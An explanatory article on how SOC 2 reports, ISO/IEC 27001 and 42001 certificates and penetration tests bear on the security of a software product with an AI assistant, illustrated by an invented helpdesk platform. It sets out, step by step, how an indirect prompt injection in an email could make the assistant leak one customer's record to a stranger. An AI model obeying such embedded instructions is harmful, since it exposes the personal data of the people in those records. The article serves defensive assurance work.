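# Security certifications and penetration testing as assurance for software with AI features

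## Certificates, audit reports, penetration tests and prompt injection: the basics

Companies that buy software usually ask the vendor for evidence of its security before they sign. The vendor often provides three documents: a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's security practices; a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security; and the summary of a recent penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into the system. All three practices are older than the AI assistants that many vendors have since added to their products. Buyers of these products have to work out what the documents establish about the assistant. An attacker can write instructions into an email, and the language model behind the assistant may follow them. Security researchers call this weakness, which ordinary software lacks, prompt injection.

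Take an invented product, a helpdesk platform for companies that answer their customers' questions by email. Its vendor has all three documents. The platform includes an AI assistant for support staff, which can

- read every email that arrives at the company's support address;
- search the company's customer records, with names, addresses, orders and earlier correspondence;
- send replies from the support address.

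The assistant has the permissions of the employee using it, so it can open any record that employee can open.

Such a system is an agent, a language model with tools it can use to act. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The agent takes in an observation, adds it to its memory, works out a next step and acts through a tool. The result goes back into its memory, and the loop starts again. For the helpdesk assistant, the observation is an email, and the tools are the record search and the outgoing mail. With these tools, the assistant could send a customer's home address to a stranger, a more serious failure than the embarrassing answer a chatbot without tools could give. The buyer wants to know whether a stranger could make the assistant do this.

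### What a certificate, an opinion and a test are

A *control* is a rule, process or technical measure that an organisation uses to reduce a risk. A rule that managers close a departing employee's accounts within a day is a control, and so is the lock on a server room. The *scope* of an audit, certificate or test is the systems, services and period it covers. Suppose the helpdesk vendor's audit covered its hosting, customer database and staff laptops from January to December, and the vendor launched the assistant the following March. The audit report would be just as valid, but the auditor would not have examined the assistant.

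*Certification* means that an independent body checks something against a published standard and confirms in writing that it conforms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of these standards but doesn't issue certificates. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a company has to get one from an external certification body, which an accreditation body may have formally recognized. ISO says a certificate can add credibility with customers, and that in some industries the law or a contract requires one.

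In accounting, *attestation* means that an accountant examines a company's controls and gives a professional opinion on them. A SOC 2 report is an attestation in this sense, and its criteria come from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body in the United States. The standards world uses the word more broadly, and *What is certification* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), formally defines certification as a "third-party attestation". A certification body either issues a certificate or withholds it, so a buyer can see the outcome immediately. An accountant's opinion comes inside a long report that may list failures and reservations, so someone has to read it. Vendors who advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified" obscure this difference.

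In a *penetration test*, specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission, within an agreed time and scope, and report how they got in. The findings depend on what the vendor asked them to attack, how many days it paid for, and who did the work. CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security testing firms, has launched a separate standard for firms that test systems built on language models. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that a firm may offer such tests without being able to carry them out well.

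### Evidence about a process and evidence about a product

Suppose one of the helpdesk vendor's controls requires a second engineer to review every software change before release. The auditor samples the changes made during the audit period and looks for a record of each review. If the records are there, the auditor has good evidence that the vendor follows its own process, but none on whether the assistant obeys instructions in an email, because the audit did not test that. The reviewing engineers may have approved the behaviour that makes the attack possible, since the assistant's job is to read emails and act on what they contain.

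To learn how the assistant behaves, a tester has to attack it, for example by sending it hostile emails and counting how often it returns another customer's data. The results are evidence about the product, which standards bodies distinguish from evidence about a process. IAF lists ISO/IEC 27001 among the programmes for certifying management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs itself, and describes product certification separately. ISO has a separate entry for testing, which it describes as a way to determine an object's characteristics.

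Product evidence goes out of date faster than process evidence. A test covers one version of the assistant, in one configuration, during the week of the test, and the vendor may switch to a different language model a week later. Process evidence doesn't show how the assistant behaves, but it is still useful because a vendor that reviewed its changes carefully all year will probably continue to do so. Problems arise when a buyer mistakes one kind of evidence for the other, which is easy to do because a vendor's controls may include an annual penetration test. An auditor can confirm that the test took place without asking whether the testers ever sent the assistant an email.

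### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text to be translated overrode the instruction to translate it. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker plants the text where the victim's assistant will read it and never interacts with the assistant directly.

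On the helpdesk platform an attack could run as follows.

1. The attacker, who has no account on the platform, writes to the support address. The email looks like an ordinary complaint but also contains sentences meant for the assistant. A human reader may never notice them: Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when they were invisible to the person viewing the page.
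2. A support employee asks the assistant to deal with the complaint. The platform puts together the text that the model will work from, its *context*: the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the full email, one after another.
3. The model treats the attacker's sentences as part of its task and calls for a search of another customer's record.
4. The platform checks whether the employee may see that record. The employee may, so the search runs and the record enters the context.
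5. The model writes a reply that contains the record, and the platform sends it to the attacker.

The attacker did not steal a password or exploit an ordinary programming error. Every permission check returned the correct result. The platform's logs show the assistant opening a customer record on behalf of an authorised employee and then answering an email, both of which it does routinely.

Computer scientists call this pattern the *confused deputy*, in which someone with few privileges gets a component with many to act on their behalf. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains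 the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The organisation is slow to notice because a trusted agent carried out each action, so the logs look legitimate. An auditor who sampled those logs for unauthorised access would also struggle to detect the attack.

The helpdesk attack is *indirect* prompt injection, because the hostile text is in material that the model reads. In *direct* prompt injection, the person using the assistant types it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that use a single term for both, but its case studies show why a buyer should care who the attacker is. One case is an email assistant that runs with its user's own access. The user already has that access, so gains nothing by tricking the assistant. An outsider has a great deal to gain,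 and needs only to send an email or a calendar invitation. The outsider might want to extract confidential information, send mail in the user's name or hide a message that the user ought to see. The injected text can also add confidential details to a reply that the user requested.

Another of their cases is a customer service chatbot for a furniture shop. The user is a customer, who might type instructions to cancel or return somebody else's order. The conventional remedy is to make the customer log in and limit the chatbot to that customer's data for the session. This remedy is harder to apply to the helpdesk platform, because its user is a support employee who needs to open any customer's record to do the job.

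*Jailbreaking* is a different attack, though people often call it "prompt injection", as Willison (2024) complained. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside a model, to make it produce what its maker trained it to refuse. Prompt injection targets an application, and works because the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere. The helpdesk attack involves nothing that a safety filter would recognise as harmful, since looking up a customer and answering an email are the assistant's ordinary duties, so a model that refuses every request for a bomb recipe might still forward the record.

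Usage is not settled, however. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A test summary that reports "prompt injection: no findings" may therefore cover only jailbreaking attempts, such as trying to make the chatbot swear. The buyer has to ask whether the testers also tried attacks through content the assistant reads, such as a hostile email.

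### Why the usual repair is missing

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack security teams already know. Many applications keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the application pastes it into a command, and the database executes it. Prompt injection is named after this attack, and the resemblance suggests that the same defenses will work against it.

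The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, argued against that expectation in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. SQL injection has a real cure, the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance with a gap in it, and the application passes the visitor's text separately as the value for that gap. The database engine never reads the text as a command, whatever it contains. This works because databases already handle commands and data differently.

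A language model has no such built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions and the stranger's email are both part of that sequence. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark the email as data or run a detector over it first. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They make attacks harder, and he recommends some of them, but he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. Willison came to a similar view. In 2022 he hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data through separate inputs, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the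 current architecture.

Modern models receive text with labels that show which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) looked inside several models and found that they identify the source of a passage largely by how it sounds, even where the label contradicts it. This adds experimental support to the NCSC's argument, which was based on how the technology works. It does not rule out that a future model could do better, and David C's own wording ("very possible", "a good chance") allows for that.

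The argument is also about models, but a buyer is buying a product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it may be possible to build a secure system around a vulnerable model if the system limits what the model can do. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. David C also relies on safeguards outside the model. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

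On the helpdesk platform, the rule restricts the assistant's search of customer records, which is a large part of what the vendor is selling. A stranger who writes to the support address has no right to search those records, so neither does the assistant while it handles the stranger's email. The vendor could let the assistant see only the records of a sender whose identity the platform has verified, or it could have an employee approve every reply. Both options are less convenient, and the second relies on an employee who may be approving the two hundredth reply of the day. If the vendor accepts neither, some risk remains, and in David C's view a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The NCSC was blunter in its 2026 advice on agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes it as telling organisations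 that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

Conventional security work still affects how much damage an attack can do. The six agencies describe an agent that, much like the helpdesk assistant, sorts support tickets and looks up account details. In their scenario, the attacker gets in through a third-party scheduling component, without using prompt injection, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. This is possible because the organisation granted broad access at the start, didn't recheck it for each request and kept its systems poorly separated. Auditors are familiar with access rights and the separation of systems, so a vendor's audit may well contain useful information about both.

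But the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents, and that the relevant standards are immature. In an ordinary access review, the reviewer would approve a support employee's access to customer records. For the helpdesk assistant, the reviewer would have to decide whether a program should have that access while it is reading a stranger's email.

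## What a SOC 2 report establishes

The AICPA calls SOC 2 an assertion-based examination, in which the vendor's management makes written claims about its system and controls, and an accountant, known as the *service auditor*, gives an opinion on them. The auditor inspects records such as access reviews, but doesn't decide which system to examine or write its controls.

*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on the US Department of Labor's website, sets out what a full SOC 2 report contains. Management describes the system and asserts that its controls work, and the auditor gives an opinion and lists the tests and their results. The report is for readers who know enough about the system to understand the report, including prospective customers. For everyone else, a vendor can also publish a SOC 3 report, which contains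 an opinion but no detailed account of the tests. A buyer with questions about an AI assistant needs the SOC 2 report, because any answers will be in the description and the tests.

### The vendor's description and promises

Management first describes the system it wants the auditor to examine, following the benchmarks in AICPA's *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025). The description covers the system's software, people, procedures and data, among other things, and sets the boundary of the examination. The helpdesk vendor could describe its whole platform or only the service that receives and stores emails. If it chose the narrower description, the auditor could examine everything inside the boundary without ever checking the assistant's settings.

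Management also chooses among five categories, which AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines roughly as follows:

- security: protection against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage;
- availability: whether customers can reach and use the system;
- processing integrity: whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised;
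- confidentiality: protection of information that the vendor must keep within a defined group;
- privacy: how the vendor collects, uses, keeps, discloses and disposes of personal information.

Every SOC 2 report must cover security, but the vendor can leave out the other four categories, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The 5 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria Explained*. Processing integrity, one of those four, is the category most closely related to prompt injection. AICPA's definition includes freedom from "unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation", and an email that redirects the assistant manipulates its processing. A vendor that omits this category is still answerable for the helpdesk attack, because mailing a customer's address to a stranger is an unauthorised disclosure under the security category. But the auditor does not have to apply the additional criteria on how the system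 processes its inputs.

The auditor measures the controls against the vendor's commitments to its customers, which appear in contracts, service level agreements and public statements such as a privacy notice. If the helpdesk vendor promises every customer that the assistant will not disclose one person's records to another, its controls must give *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that it will keep this promise. If the vendor promises only to take appropriate security measures, the auditor has much less to measure the controls against. The AICPA revised its guidance in 2022 partly to make vendors more specific. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) advises vendors to check whether they disclose their principal commitments in sufficient detail, and warns that pointing to a description published elsewhere is often not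 enough.

The description should also include some past incidents. BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* quotes the rule, which applies to "identified system incidents" that resulted from badly designed or ineffective controls, or that caused a significant failure to meet commitments. A buyer should read this part, but the vendor may have had such an incident without identifying it, because a leak through the helpdesk platform's assistant looks like routine work in the logs.

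### Tests, exceptions and the opinion

A *Type 1* report covers the design of the controls on a single date. The auditor considers whether the controls would meet the criteria if followed, and gives no opinion on whether anyone followed them. In May the helpdesk vendor could write its rule on reviewing software changes, then receive a clean Type 1 report in June. A *Type 2* report covers a period, often three to twelve months, and includes an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout.

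To reach that opinion, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work, inspects records and sometimes repeats a control to see whether the result is the same. For a control that operates hundreds of times a year, the auditor usually inspects a sample. In an example with invented numbers, the helpdesk vendor released 1,200 software changes during the year and requires a second engineer to review each one. The auditor picks 25 changes at random and looks for the record of each review.

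| Changes that skipped review | Share of all changes | Chance that all 25 sampled changes have a review |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 20% | under 1% |
| 60 | 5% | about 27% |
| 12 | 1% | about 78% |

A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the vendor does not routinely ignore its rule, but weak evidence that nobody ever broke it.

Suppose the auditor finds that 24 changes were reviewed and that an engineer released one without review. The auditor lists the unreviewed change as an *exception* in the test results, then judges how much it matters, perhaps by testing more changes or looking for another control that would have caught a bad release. If the vendor still meets the criteria, the opinion is *unqualified*, or clean, but the exception stays in the test results, where a hurried buyer may miss it. If the vendor fails a criterion, the auditor may give a *qualified* opinion, which means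 that the controls were effective except for a stated problem. An *adverse* opinion means that the failures were too widespread for a qualified opinion, and a *disclaimer* means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion.

By the time a buyer reads the report, the period it covers has ended. Vendors often address the time since then with a *bridge letter*, an unaudited statement from their own management that nothing important has changed. If the helpdesk vendor launched the assistant after the period ended, this letter may be the only document in the package that could mention it.

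### Duties left to customers and suppliers

Some controls work only if the customer does something too. These customer responsibilities are called *complementary user entity controls*, and the vendor has to list them in its description. For the helpdesk platform, they might include closing the accounts of support employees who leave, limiting which employees can open customer records, and turning on a setting that requires an employee to approve every reply the assistant drafts. If the vendor's design depends on that approval, the auditor's opinion assumes that customers have turned the setting on. A customer that lets the assistant send replies without approval is then using the product outside the conditions of the opinion.

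Suppliers are a larger omission for AI features. The helpdesk vendor doesn't run its own language model. It sends the assistant's context to a model company, which returns the text of the next step. Such a supplier is called a *subservice organisation*, and the vendor's management can treat it in two ways. With the *inclusive method*, the description includes the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor examines them too. With the *carve-out method*, the description identifies the service the supplier provides, but the examination excludes the supplier's controls. The inclusive method needs the supplier's cooperation, and a large model company has little reason to admit the auditors of every small customer, so the helpdesk vendor will probably use the carve-out method.

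The helpdesk vendor remains responsible for managing its supplier, because the criteria cover risks from vendors and business partners. As evidence, an auditor might accept a record that the helpdesk vendor obtained the model company's own SOC 2 report that year, read it and followed up any exceptions. That report could help establish, for example, which of the model company's employees can read customers' text. But the helpdesk attack depends on both companies' systems, because the model treats an email as an instruction and the helpdesk software lets the model search records. Each auditor could examine one company thoroughly without considering how the two systems interact.

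SOC 2 allows the carve-out, but some other examinations that accountants offer do not. The *Comparison* appendix explains that in a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which usually covers a company's entire cybersecurity programme, management is responsible for all the programme's controls, including those a third party performs.

### The current criteria applied to the assistant

The criteria now in force are the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023). Secureframe, which sells compliance software, counts 61 criteria across the five categories. The AICPA has proposed replacements and is taking comments on them until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

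A criterion states an outcome, and the vendor decides how to reach it. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, writes that the criteria document "does not define" the controls. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, and it changed only these points in 2022. The auditor doesn't have to assess whether the vendor has addressed every point. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the auditor assesses whether the vendor's controls materially meet the criteria. However, the audit firm Wolf & Company, in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, describes the revised points as introducing "new control requirements", which is stricter than the AICPA's own text.

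Five groups of criteria are relevant to the helpdesk assistant. All five are in the security category, so they apply even if the vendor chose no other category.

#### Risk assessment

The vendor has to identify the risks to its commitments and decide what to do about them. AICPA counts the introduction of new products and technologies as a source of risk, so a vendor that launches an AI assistant should consider the risks the assistant brings. EY explains that the 2022 points of focus divide the work into steps: identify threats and vulnerabilities, estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, and consider what risk remains after the controls. Management can accept the remaining risk, reduce it or share it.

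An auditor would look for a risk register (a dated list of risks, each with an owner and a rating) and for minutes showing that managers discussed it. The helpdesk vendor's register might list "prompt injection through incoming email", with a filter as the control and a note that the head of product accepts the remaining risk. A good auditor could ask why the vendor believes the filter works. If the vendor had named a serious risk and done nothing about it, the auditor could also object to the design of its controls. Nobody would test the assistant by attacking it at this stage, and a "medium" likelihood rating may be only one manager's guess.

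#### Monitoring

Under this heading, the vendor has to check that its controls are present and working. One point of focus gives penetration testing as an example of an evaluation that management can use. Hicomply (2023), another seller of compliance software, lists it there alongside internal audit and independent certification, such as an ISO certificate. The vendor may be able to satisfy the auditor with other evaluations instead.

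If the vendor commissions a penetration test, the auditor would normally want to see the testers' report and records showing that engineers fixed what the testers found. A test that covered only the login page, the customer database and the network would produce both. Monitoring is the only one of the five groups in which testers are at all likely to attack the assistant, and they would do so only if the vendor had put it in scope. The same point of focus also means that a buyer's three documents may not be independent, because the SOC 2 auditor may have used both the penetration test and the ISO certificate as evidence.

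#### Access

The access criteria cover how the vendor grants and removes access and prevents unauthorized access. Typical evidence is a list of accounts with their roles, a manager's signature on a quarterly review, and records showing that the vendor closed departing employees' accounts on time. The auditor might choose 25 employees and compare each one's access with what their job requires. Since 2022, the points of focus have also encouraged vendors to consider system and service accounts, which programs use to connect to other programs.

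This could bring the assistant into the review if it had its own account, but it uses the employee's permissions, so a reviewer working through the account list will not find it. An auditor testing access would also check that the permission system enforces its rules, which it does throughout the helpdesk attack.

#### Vulnerability detection

The system operations criteria cover how the vendor detects and handles security problems in a running system. Most vendors run a scanner, a program that checks servers and software components for known flaws. The auditor would ask for a sample of the monthly scans and for proof that engineers fixed the serious findings within the vendor's own deadline, perhaps thirty days.

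A conventional scanner would not test how the assistant responds to a persuasive email sent to a support address. Alerts are more promising. An alarm in the vendor's monitoring system that goes off when one session opens two hundred customer records in a minute could catch a clumsy attack through the assistant, but it would miss an attacker who wanted a single record. The auditor would check that the alarm exists and that someone responded when it went off.

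#### Change management

The vendor has to authorise, test and approve changes before it releases them. Wolf & Company stress that nobody should approve or test their own work. The 2022 revision added a point of focus on software patches. Suitable evidence would be the change record, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release.

Suppose one of the 1,200 changes in the illustrative example switched the assistant to a different language model. The chance that the auditor's sample of 25 includes this change is about 2%. If it does, the auditor checks that someone reviewed and tested the change under the vendor's procedure. The tests may have shown that the new model answers customers politely and in the right language, but they would include hostile emails only if the vendor's procedure called for them.

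Some changes might not be among the 1,200. If a product manager can edit the assistant's standing instructions in an administration screen, the edit may leave no record in the system that the auditor samples. A model company may also update its model without the vendor releasing anything. The auditor can then accurately report that every sampled change went through review, even though the assistant's behaviour has changed in a way the vendor didn't count as a change.

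### What audit firms add for AI clients

An auditor can examine an AI feature more closely, but the AICPA has no binding rules on the subject, so firms have developed their own practices, and these differ. Schellman's *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026) starts from the logins, user permissions and infrastructure that AI systems share with other software. Its auditors would therefore apply the principles they use for ordinary systems, and would also want a thorough understanding of the application's design, configuration and data handling. The firm says that it has "nothing authoritative to cite from the AICPA", and offers its approach as an opinion.

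In its own advice on AI, Baker Tilly goes into much more detail about controls that a client might add. The firm's suggestions include

- a record of every model update, retraining and change of architecture;
- logs of how the model behaves, and traceable records of interactions with the AI system;
- tests of accuracy, bias and error rates before release;
- limits on who can modify or retrain a model;
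- procedures for responding if someone compromises the model.

It ties several of these to processing integrity, the category a vendor can omit. It also notes that the AICPA has not formally incorporated ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, or other AI frameworks into SOC 2. KPMG expects AI to affect several stages of an examination, including the risk assessment, the system description and the controls.

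If a customer complained that a stranger had received her address, the helpdesk platform's vendor could use the logs and change records on Baker Tilly's list to find the email that entered the assistant's context, the search that followed, and the model in use that day. But an auditor can confirm that these records exist without checking any of them for signs of an attack. Tests of accuracy and error rates also generally measure how a model handles ordinary questions rather than attacks. Baker Tilly's most relevant recommendation for the helpdesk attack is that input data be "accurate, complete, and authorized", but this is hard to apply to a support address, which exists to receive email from strangers.

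Two helpdesk vendors could both hold clean Type 2 reports for the same year and category. One auditor might have tested access to the servers that run the AI assistant and a sample of software changes. The other might also have inspected the model's change history, the prompt logs and the pre-release test results. Both opinions would use much the same standard wording, so the difference would show only in the list of tests and perhaps in the vendor's description of its controls.

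### Who chooses the boundary and the auditor

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has built security products, thinks the main weakness of SOC 2 is structural. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, he points out that the vendor defines the boundary of the system and selects the auditor. The vendor has an incentive to leave its weakest processes outside that boundary and to time the examination to miss a bad period. Controls can weaken after the report is issued. Audit firms get repeat business by working quickly and keeping their clients happy.

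Other accountants share the concern about speed. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, has reported their warnings that high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA has published a list of common deficiencies and requires peer reviews of accounting firms to cover SOC work. Zeltser says he knows of no firm disciplined for a lax examination. His criticism concerns genuine reports, not the alleged fabrication of reports in the case of the compliance company Delve.

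Yet Zeltser does not oppose SOC 2, and his history of it explains why. Its predecessor, SAS 70, was a 1992 auditing standard for controls that could affect a customer's financial statements. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American public companies needed evidence that their suppliers' controls worked, and SAS 70 reports became the usual way to provide it. Vendors then began to advertise the reports as proof of security, although the standard contained no security criteria. The auditor evaluated only the controls the vendor chose to present, so a vendor with only three good controls could, in principle, present just those three. Gartner, a research firm, called the misuse of these reports "deceptive and harmful".

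The AICPA began to replace SAS 70 in 2010, and SOC 2 fixed the older standard's worst faults. The Trust Services Criteria give every vendor the same list of outcomes to meet, so a vendor can no longer limit the report to the few controls it does well. Management also has to sign a written assertion, which makes it formally accountable for the claims in the report. The vendor can still choose a narrow scope, but it has to describe the system covered, and a customer can compare that description with the product it is buying.

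This is a good answer on the boundary if someone reads the description. The buyer of the helpdesk platform could search it for the assistant and the model company in a few minutes, and ask about anything missing. Zeltser similarly advises buyers to find out which systems and processes the vendor excluded. The answer is weaker on the choice of auditor, because the reader can see which tests the auditor lists and how many exceptions came up, but not how hard the auditor looked. A report with no exceptions might come from an excellent vendor or an undemanding auditor. The audit firm's reputation helps a little, and Zeltser values a report from "a trusted audit firm".

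### What a clean Type 2 report supports

A clean Type 2 report from a competent auditor gives a buyer reason to believe that the vendor operated the controls it described, within the stated boundary, for the whole period. This is useful even for a product with an AI assistant, because many of the ways to lose customer data do not involve language models. A former engineer may still have a working password, or a server may lack a patch issued months ago. The auditor has tested the vendor's procedures for preventing such failures. Any one of them could expose the whole customer database, while the helpdesk attack, as described, takes one record.

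The report can also give a customer some confidence in how the vendor will respond after an attack on the assistant. If the auditor found that the vendor keeps its logs, investigates alerts and follows its incident procedure, the customer can expect the same people to respond when the assistant sends a record to the wrong address. They can respond only once they learn of it, possibly from the person who received the record.

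## What ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates establish

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is far shorter than a SOC 2 report. The certification body DNV issued one, *Management System Certificate* (2024), to Heimdall Power, a Norwegian company that makes hardware and software for power grids. It gives the company's address, the edition of the standard, the validity dates and the scope, which includes the design, development, operation and support of those products. Such certificates don't list the risks the company identified, the controls it chose or the faults the auditor found.

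DNV confirmed that Heimdall Power's *management system* conforms to the standard. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to decide how to handle information security (or AI, for ISO/IEC 42001), carry out those decisions, check the results and correct problems.

### From scope to Statement of Applicability

The helpdesk vendor would first set the scope, for example "development, operation and support of the helpdesk platform". It would then write down a method for assessing risks, apply it and give each risk an owner. As under SOC 2, it can reduce, share or accept a risk, and it can also avoid one by dropping the activity.

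The vendor may take its controls from any source, but it must compare them with Annex A, a list of 93 controls in the 2022 edition, to make sure it hasn't overlooked one it needs. It records the outcome in a *Statement of Applicability*, which lists the controls it considers necessary, its reasons for including them and whether it has implemented each one. The vendor must also justify leaving out any control in Annex A. A company whose staff all work from home could exclude some of the controls on offices, but a software company would struggle to justify excluding security testing.

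After that, the vendor audits itself at planned intervals, and its senior managers review the results. If the internal auditor finds that engineers released an update to the assistant without a test that the vendor's own rules require, the vendor has to run the missing test and look for the cause of the omission. It might then change its release system to block untested updates.

ISO/IEC 27001 gives every vendor the same procedure for deciding which controls it needs, so two certified companies with similar products can have quite different protections. SOC 2, by contrast, sets common outcomes for all vendors.

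### The certification audit and the three-year cycle

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard jointly with ISO, says certifiers "have to be accredited by a national accreditation body". But an unaccredited firm can still issue a certificate, so a buyer should look for the accreditor's mark. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, check certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems, and against further rules for information security.

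The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the main documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, and judges whether the vendor is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and inspects records to see whether the vendor does what its documents describe. The vendor must correct any major fault before it can receive the certificate. For a minor fault, an acceptable plan to correct it is usually enough.

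A certificate lasts up to three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a *surveillance audit*, which is shorter and covers only part of the system, and carries out a fuller audit before the certificate expires. For example, DNV first certified Heimdall Power on 30 June 2022, and the certificate ran until 30 June 2025. That certificate was for the 2013 edition of the standard. Certified companies had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, so any certificate for the 2013 edition that a helpdesk vendor still shows buyers has expired.

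The standard requires a new risk assessment when the vendor proposes a significant change, so the vendor should examine its assistant before launch. But if it launches the assistant a month after certification, the certifier may not see that work until its next visit, which may be eleven months away. The visit might also be too short to examine the assistant closely. Certifiers base the length of an audit mainly on how many people work within the scope, then adjust it for complexity. An assistant that reads every incoming email may not add any staff, so the audit may not get much longer.

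### The Annex A controls that apply to the assistant

Control 8.8 requires the vendor to find out about technical vulnerabilities in the systems it uses, evaluate its exposure and act. The control suits a published flaw in a software component, because the component's maker normally issues a fix and the auditor can check when the vendor installed it. Prompt injection has no such patch, although the vendor can still evaluate its exposure. Even for ordinary flaws, certification doesn't guarantee that people follow the procedure. Equifax, an American credit bureau, was already certified when attackers in 2017 used a known flaw that its staff had failed to patch and exposed the personal data of more than 147 million people.

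Control 8.26, one of several on secure development, requires the vendor to specify and approve security requirements for its applications. The vendor could require that text in an incoming email never cause the assistant to open another customer's record, which might lead an engineer to limit the assistant's record search. But the vendor writes its own requirements, and it might specify only two-factor login and data encryption.

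Control 8.29, the closest to the buyer's question, requires the vendor to define and carry out security testing during development. It doesn't specify the attacks, the number of attempts or a pass mark. One vendor might test for SQL injection and broken logins, while another might include two hundred hostile emails in its tests and deal with the failures. An auditor could find the test plan and results in order in both cases, and both vendors would write "applicable, implemented" beside the control in their Statements of Applicability.

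Controls 5.19 to 5.23 cover suppliers and cloud services, including the company that runs the assistant's language model. The vendor has to agree security terms with its suppliers and monitor changes in their services. Under control 5.22, on monitoring and change, an attentive vendor would require notice before the model company replaces the model and then repeat its attack tests on the new model, while a less attentive vendor would only request and file the model company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate once a year.

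### Accepting prompt injection as a risk

The standard requires the vendor to set its own criteria for accepting risks. For example, a vendor might score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Its managers might then let a risk's owner accept any risk that scores 8 or less.

The vendor's security team lists the risk that an incoming email makes the assistant disclose a customer's record, and scores it 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Multiplying the two gives 12, so the vendor has to act. It adds a filter that looks for suspicious instructions in emails and lowers the likelihood score to 2, which reduces the risk score to 8. The head of product, who owns the risk, signs to accept the remaining risk, and the vendor adds the filter to its records of controls.

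The vendor can show the certifier's auditor a documented method, a scored risk, a control and the owner's signature, and the auditor can confirm that the filter is running. On this evidence the vendor conforms to the standard, and its certificate remains valid even though a well-written email still gets past the filter. A competitor with an acceptance limit of 6 would have to do more about the same risk, perhaps by requiring an employee to approve every reply, but would receive an identical certificate.

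A demanding auditor has grounds to object, because the standard calls for a realistic assessment of likelihood and for valid results. If the score of 2 is a guess, the auditor could record a fault in the risk assessment. If the vendor has tested the filter, the results may justify the score or require a higher one. Even with a higher score, the vendor can raise its acceptance limit, provided its managers approve the change and apply it consistently.

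Risk acceptance is sensible because no company can remove every risk and somebody should take responsibility for the rest. The difficulty for the buyer is that the vendor's managers accept the risk on behalf of the people whose records are in the system. A buyer can ask for the Statement of Applicability, but it lists controls, while the accepted score and the signature are in the risk register and the treatment plan, which vendors normally don't share. A buyer can reasonably ask the vendor directly whether it has accepted prompt injection as a risk, at what level and on what evidence.

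### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, follows the same sequence as ISO/IEC 27001: scope, risk assessment, controls, Statement of Applicability, internal audit and correction. It applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI, so a buyer should check which of these activities the certificate covers. A helpdesk vendor's certificate could cover its staff's use of AI to write code but not the AI assistant it sells.

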